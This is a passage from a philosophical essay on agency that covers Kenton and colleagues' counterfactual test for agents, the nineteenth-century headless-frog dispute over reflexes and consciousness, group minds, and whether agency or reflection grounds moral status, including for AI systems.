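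The science writer Philip Ball defends the idea in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error for treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations when it is one of the things that mechanisms explain. Melting is a real process even though we can describe it as the breaking of bonds between molecules. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but we still need optics and neuroscience to explain how they see. Similarly, selection gave foxes a tendency to chase hares, but that doesn't tell us whether a fox with hungry cubs and a sore leg will chase a particular hare. Ball suggests that a theory of agency could explain how organisms combine such considerations and decide between conflicting goals.

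Ball concedes that some enthusiasts have claimed too much, and his reply shows that agency can be real and have a mechanism. It answers the challenge about research less well, because biologists already study how animals make decisions, and he describes what a theory of agency might do without offering one. Fulda also sets a demanding standard for defenders, requiring a scientific account of agency to show both where agency fits among the causes of things and why we can't explain those things without it.

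DiFrisco and Gawne go too far in the other direction when they write that attributing goals to systems that can't report them is arbitrary. Adams and Dickinson's rats couldn't report anything, but the experimenters spoiled one food and not another, and so found out which one the rats were pressing a lever for. That experiment depended on the hypothesis that the rats had a goal and knew how to reach it. Such an experiment is much harder to devise for a healing wound, so DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is stronger for organisms that can't learn what their actions achieve.

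### Whether it would have acted differently

Zachary Kenton and colleagues generalised this kind of experiment in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Their test of agency is whether a system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

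Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability *p* and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | Chance if it tries to go left |
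|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse usually slides the wrong way | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

We put the mouse in each situation many times so that it can learn how things work there. If it ends up trying to go right in the original situation and left in the others, it is adapting to what its actions achieve. A mouse that just headed for where the cheese usually is would do well until it started sliding the wrong way, and then it would fail, as most of Hershberger's chicks did.

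The same method can separate goals from means. Suppose we start handing out cheese wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent makes the best choice available and can respond to each change. When two agents share a goal, as when a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, these assumptions fail and the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

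Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as part of the system. The thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it can't adapt to controlling an air conditioner instead of a heater. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known it would control an air conditioner. The thermostat and its design process together do adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learners similarly. A program that no longer learns after training is usually not an agent on its own, but it is part of one if we include the training.

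By this standard, design and natural selection are equivalent. A single *E. coli* presumably couldn't learn to swim differently if tumbling less began to take it away from food, but if this went on long enough, mutants that responded differently would take over. The bacterium and the thermostat each meet the standard only when considered together with the process that produced them, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent and the thermostat as a non-agent.

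Including that process seems to make the condition too broad, though. A carpenter who knew that a door had a bigger gap under it would have cut a thicker doorstop, so the doorstop and the carpenter together also adapt. This doesn't give the doorstop even a small share of agency, because the carpenter does all the adapting. Likewise, the engineers do the adapting for the thermostat, and the controller on Mars does it for Peacocke's body.

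A better question therefore seems to be whether the system does its own adapting. A rat does when, within its lifetime, it stops pressing a lever that no longer brings food. So does a company that changes its procedures when they stop working, unless a regulator has to change them for it. Pettit's robot would be a better candidate for agency if it could learn to compensate for swapped connections to its wheels. An engineer would still have given it the goal, but that would make no difference.

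## Whether agency is the mark of a mind

If Pettit's robot learned to compensate for swapped wheels and passed every other test, it might be an agent. James made the further claim that pursuing fixed ends by variable means is a sign of a mind. By 1890, physiologists had been arguing about that inference for almost forty years, mostly over the behavior of decapitated frogs.

### The headless frog

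In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments in which a headless frog that had lost one foot wiped acid off its body with the other. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the version that later textbooks taught. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. Once the frog has wiped the acid away, the experimenter washes it, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot it used and applies the acid again. Some frogs then rub the thigh against something nearby instead of using the other foot.

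The English physiologist Marshall Hall had explained such wiping as a reflex, in which a signal passes from the skin to the spinal cord and straight back out to the muscles. Pflüger and his ally George Henry Lewes thought the change of foot refuted this. In James's version of their argument, if the acid sets off the right leg as a trigger sets off one barrel of a shotgun, then cutting off the right foot should spoil the wiping without setting off the left barrel. Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the spinal cord itself feels and wills.

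The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nerves could have learned these movements while it still had a brain. Physiologists responded by holding one of the frog's legs at a right angle to its body and putting acid on that leg. The other leg slowly rose to the same odd position and wiped the acid off, a movement few frogs can have practised. This is a good answer if Lotze meant that the spinal cord stores particular movements, but a poor one if the cord has a general way of bringing a foot to the irritation, since that would work in new positions too.

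Friedrich Goltz removed only the cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. In 1869 he reported that such frogs would often escape from under an inverted jar by swimming back down to the rim, just as James's intact frog does. By the 1870s, physiologists largely agreed about what a frog could do after each operation:

| What the experimenter removes | What the frog can still do | What it no longer does |
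|---|---|---|
| The cerebral hemispheres | Swim, jump round an obstacle when irritated, escape from under a jar | Feed itself, or start moving without a stimulus |
| Everything above the medulla, the lowest part of the brain | Turn over when laid on its back | Jump |
| The whole brain | Wipe off acid, changing feet if necessary | Turn over, or breathe |

The frog loses its abilities a few at a time, so the table doesn't show an obvious point at which it stops having a mind. Even the frog in the last row varies its means.

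### Lewes's dilemma and Huxley's answer

Lewes argued that whatever behaviour his opponents picked as the sign of sensation and will, he would find it in a headless frog. They would then have to grant that the headless frog feels, or admit that behaviour gives no reason to think that an intact frog or another person does.

In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down its back. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled away on its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he irritated the rear, the hind legs made crawling movements while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the stillness of the hind legs in the first case proves that the rear half has no will, the stillness of the front legs in the second proves the same about the front half, which contains the entire brain.

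The English biologist T. H. Huxley accepted that behaviour proves nothing about conscious control. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he agreed that the frog's wiping looks as purposive as anything an intact frog could do. But he thought consciousness has no more effect on an animal's movements than a steam whistle has on the movement of a locomotive. He also thought consciousness depends on the front of the brain. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing if someone burns his feet, though tickling them makes his legs draw up sharply. Huxley reasoned that if a man's cord isn't conscious, a frog's is unlikely to be.

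Huxley's most striking case was a French sergeant with a head wound. Every few weeks, for 15 to 30 hours, the sergeant showed no sign of pain when given electric shocks or pricked with pins. He still dressed, ate, smoked and walked about. If someone put an obstacle in his way, he bumped into it gently, felt it over and went round it. Huxley took him to be unconscious. If he was, he passed James's test without a conscious mind. But his failure to react to pins and shocks doesn't prove that he experienced nothing, and Huxley had just denied that behaviour can settle such questions.

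Lewes replied that destroying an animal's medulla stops its breathing, yet nobody thinks the medulla does the breathing alone. Losing consciousness after a brain injury therefore doesn't show that the brain alone produces consciousness. This is fair, but it gives no reason to think a spinal cord can produce consciousness without a brain, any more than lungs can breathe without a medulla.

In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), Huxley called the question of the frog's consciousness totally insoluble. In 1874 he claimed "most complete assurance" that the frog with the severed cord was an insensible machine, though he admitted that logic couldn't refute someone who believed the cord had a separate consciousness that couldn't make itself known to the brain. He could reasonably call this probable, but his argument doesn't support complete assurance.

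No experiment ended the dispute. Klein argues that physiologists came to agree with Huxley because research that explained behaviour by reflexes was flourishing. In his view, choosing a behavioural sign of consciousness means adopting a convention, which we should judge by the research it makes possible rather than as true or false. That seems to go too far, because there may be a fact about whether a frog is in pain even if we have no agreed test for it.

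Klein is more helpful on what a "mark" is. A card in a library's catalogue is a mark that the book is on the shelf, though the book may be missing and some books have no card. James's criterion could likewise be a good sign of a mind even if headless frogs are exceptions. However, we trust library cards because people have checked them against the shelves, and each of us can check for consciousness directly only in our own case.

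### What James committed himself to

James adopted Pflüger and Lewes's principle about ends and means, but didn't endorse their conclusion about the spinal cord. The physiologists disagreed about whether the headless frog wipes its leg *for* an end, so someone could accept the principle and still side with Huxley.

James returned to the dispute in his chapter on the automaton theory, as he called Huxley's view. As a medical student in 1869, he had begun an essay defending it. By 1890 he thought that neither side could win by arguing from evidence about frogs. We can start from the spinal cord, which acts intelligently though apparently unconscious, and infer that the hemispheres work just as mechanically, but we can equally start from the hemispheres, whose intelligence comes with consciousness, and infer that the cord has a lower degree of it.

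James rejected the automaton theory on other grounds. A simple nervous system does a few things reliably. A complex one can respond to tiny differences in its surroundings, but this makes it unstable, so its behaviour is like a throw of the dice. James suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour of the animal's interests. This would explain why we are most conscious when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and least conscious when we act from habit. He added that pleasures mostly accompany what is good for us and pains what is harmful. He saw no reason for this if feelings had no effects, since being burned could then just as well be delightful.

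James's argument about pain is his best, and it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks, like Huxley, that feelings are a mere by-product. It isn't a problem for someone who thinks a pain simply is a process in the brain, since that process can make an animal pull its foot away. James called the evidence circumstantial and left open how a feeling could affect a nerve.

In the same chapter, James argued that a body, considered only physically, has no interests, which poses a problem for his test. Its organs work in a certain way, and it survives or doesn't. Survival becomes an end only for a conscious being that wants it, or for an onlooker who supplies the end. He wrote that with consciousness "real ends appear for the first time" in the world.

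If this is right, an observer can't first establish that the headless frog has an end of its own and then infer that it is conscious. Without assuming consciousness, the observer can establish only that the acid keeps coming off. James could still argue that consciousness best explains this, but he would have to show that a spinal cord couldn't do it unconsciously, which he had left open.

### States that are about something

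"Mind" can mean several things, and the frog dispute was mainly about consciousness. In the same year as Huxley's lecture, the philosopher Franz Brentano proposed another mark of the mental in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that nothing physical is. Fear, for example, is always fear of something, and a belief is always a belief about something.

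Agency as Pettit defines it implies states that are about something. The robot's representations are about the bottles, and its goal is about how the bottles should be. If being about something is enough for a mind, the robot has one. One objection is that Dretske's fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank, and hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. Pettit's defender can answer that the robot, unlike the gauge, uses its states to guide its own behaviour. But a thermostat does this too, so it is a weak criterion for having a mind. Brentano would also have denied that the robot has a mind, because he thought that all mental phenomena are conscious.

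Burge rejects the implication, since he counts the paramecium as an agent. On his view, psychology begins with perception and agency appears below that level, so James's test would at best identify agents, some of which have no minds. Whether agency implies aboutness therefore depends on whether we define agents as having representations, as Pettit does, or count the paramecium as an agent without them.

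Something can have states about the world without being an agent. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who think about the weather and hope for sun but are not disposed to do anything. One objection is that part of hoping for sun is being ready to bring it about if one could. That may be true of hopes, but it is less plausible for beliefs. A forecasting program, for example, has states that track tomorrow's rain but needn't have any goal concerning the rain.

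### Conscious experience

Several accounts of agency do not require consciousness. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He thinks we should decide whether a system is an intentional agent by asking whether that description explains it well. Dung does not require consciousness either, but he grants that this is controversial for agents that act for reasons.

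Some of the best evidence for separating agency from consciousness comes from a patient known as TN, who lost his entire primary visual cortex after two strokes and reported seeing nothing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk down a corridor without telling him it contained obstacles, and he went round them all. Something in him represented the obstacles and steered him, apparently without any visual experience. But TN was awake and knew that he was walking, so this shows that a particular representation can be unconscious, not that a wholly unconscious thing can be an agent.

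On the other side, James and Steward both connect agency with having a point of view. On this view, an outcome is a goal *for* a creature only if it matters to the creature, and mattering is a kind of feeling. If feelings affect behaviour, a rat may stop pressing a lever for spoiled sugar partly because the thought of the sugar disgusts it. But a program that stores the sugar's value as a number also stops, and the number seems to work as a goal. Consciousness may be how some animals are agents without being necessary for agency in general.

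Consciousness doesn't seem to imply agency either. A creature that felt a constant dull ache but could neither act nor direct its thoughts would be conscious without pursuing anything. If James was right that feeling evolved to steer behaviour, we shouldn't expect to find such a creature in nature, but the idea of one isn't contradictory. People with locked-in syndrome are a weaker example. They can move little except their eyes, but Dung counts them as agents with very little power to affect the world, since they can still plan.

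### Reasoning about one's own attitudes

"Mind" sometimes means the power to think about one's own beliefs and goals, which only people are known to have. Pettit uses this power to distinguish personal agents from non-personal ones. A dog is a non-personal agent because it forms beliefs reliably and acts on them, but never asks whether the evidence supports them. A personal agent can ask this. It can also tell others what it believes and intends, and they can hold it to what it said.

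Minimal agency doesn't imply this power, as the robot shows. Davidson thought that anything with beliefs must have it. He argued that to believe something, one must be able to be surprised, which means realising that one's belief was false. That requires the concept of a belief, which he thought only language users have. But a rat that finds a familiar passage blocked may look surprised and try another. It has to register that the passage is blocked, but we needn't suppose that it also thinks about its earlier belief.

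The reverse inference, that personal agents are also agents in the minimal sense, is much safer. Someone who checks a belief in order to get it right is pursuing a goal, and someone who changes her plans as a result is acting on how she represents things.

### Whether a company is conscious

A company may have a mind in some senses and not in others. It keeps records about its customers, and its board can ask whether last year's forecast was justified. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups which hold themselves to consistency in this way are personal as well as intentional subjects. His later account of group agency includes giving the group a voice. Pettit (2023) adds a capacity for commitment, but a company could meet all these conditions without feeling anything.

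Pettit has also asked whether such groups are conscious. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), he accepts a mild form of group consciousness that he hopes is not too mysterious, though Schwitzgebel finds his exact commitments unclear. Schwitzgebel has defended the much stronger claim that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists usually think that consciousness depends on how a physical system is organised, and they would presumably grant it to intelligent aliens whose brains were spread over many separate bodies. The United States also has a vast number of parts that exchange information, and it monitors itself and responds to threats, so it is hard to say what the aliens have that it lacks.

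List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that groups feel nothing. He draws on integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, over and above what they do separately. In the usual version of the theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated one can be conscious. The cells of an employee's brain affect one another many times a second, while two departments may exchange a few emails a day, so the employees would be conscious and the company would not.

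*What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that this conclusion is premature, because a group could in principle be integrated enough. That seems right, but it applies only to future or imaginary groups unless someone shows that an actual company comes close. The theory is also highly controversial. And we can't simply ask a company how it feels, because an employee would write the answer.

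### Moral status

A thing has moral status if we owe it some consideration for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status without being responsible for what it does, while a company may be responsible for what it does without having moral status. List's conditions for free will are intentional agency, a choice between alternatives, and control over the resulting action, and a company could arguably meet all three without feeling anything.

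Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does it no harm, because nothing he does can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. James similarly holds that only consciousness creates interests. If they are right, agency without feeling gives a thing no moral status, and a company's rights must ultimately rest on the interests of people.

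Others think goals are enough. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be faithful, and he deceives her for years without her finding out or feeling any worse. Many people think her life has gone worse for her because she didn't get something she deeply wanted. If frustrating a desire can harm someone who never feels the effects, feeling may not be what matters. But the woman is conscious, and her marriage means something to her. The example shows that we can harm her in ways she doesn't feel, and it leaves open whether we could harm something that has never felt anything.

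The idea has consequences that are hard to accept if we apply it to minimal agents. Someone who keeps laying a bottle on its side frustrates the robot's only goal. Even if this harmed the robot only a millionth as much as a broken leg harms a person, doing it to two million robots would be worse than breaking someone's leg. Anyone who thinks that agency can ground moral status therefore has good reason to require more than minimal agency.

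*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and "robust agency" as two separate routes by which an AI system might matter morally. It describes three increasingly demanding levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject those attitudes, and a rational agent can assess whether they are justified. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled sugar might reach the lowest level, but a thermostat or Pettit's robot, with its single fixed goal, probably wouldn't.

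Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini require less in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that beliefs and desires may be enough for a system to have wellbeing even if it isn't conscious. They think some existing programs may qualify, ones in which a language model stores its plans and observations and uses them to decide what to do next. These programs still have a much richer kind of agency than standing bottles upright requires.

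Philosophers influenced by Kant think reflection matters to moral status because a being who can judge its own goals treats them as worth pursuing, and so makes the same kind of claim on others that we make on them. Someone who agrees with Singer will say that if a system feels nothing, endorsing its goals is only another layer of processing. Reflection can't be necessary for moral status, because babies and rats lack it and we still shouldn't hurt them. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that it is sufficient, and that this is enough reason for companies to start assessing their systems for reflection.
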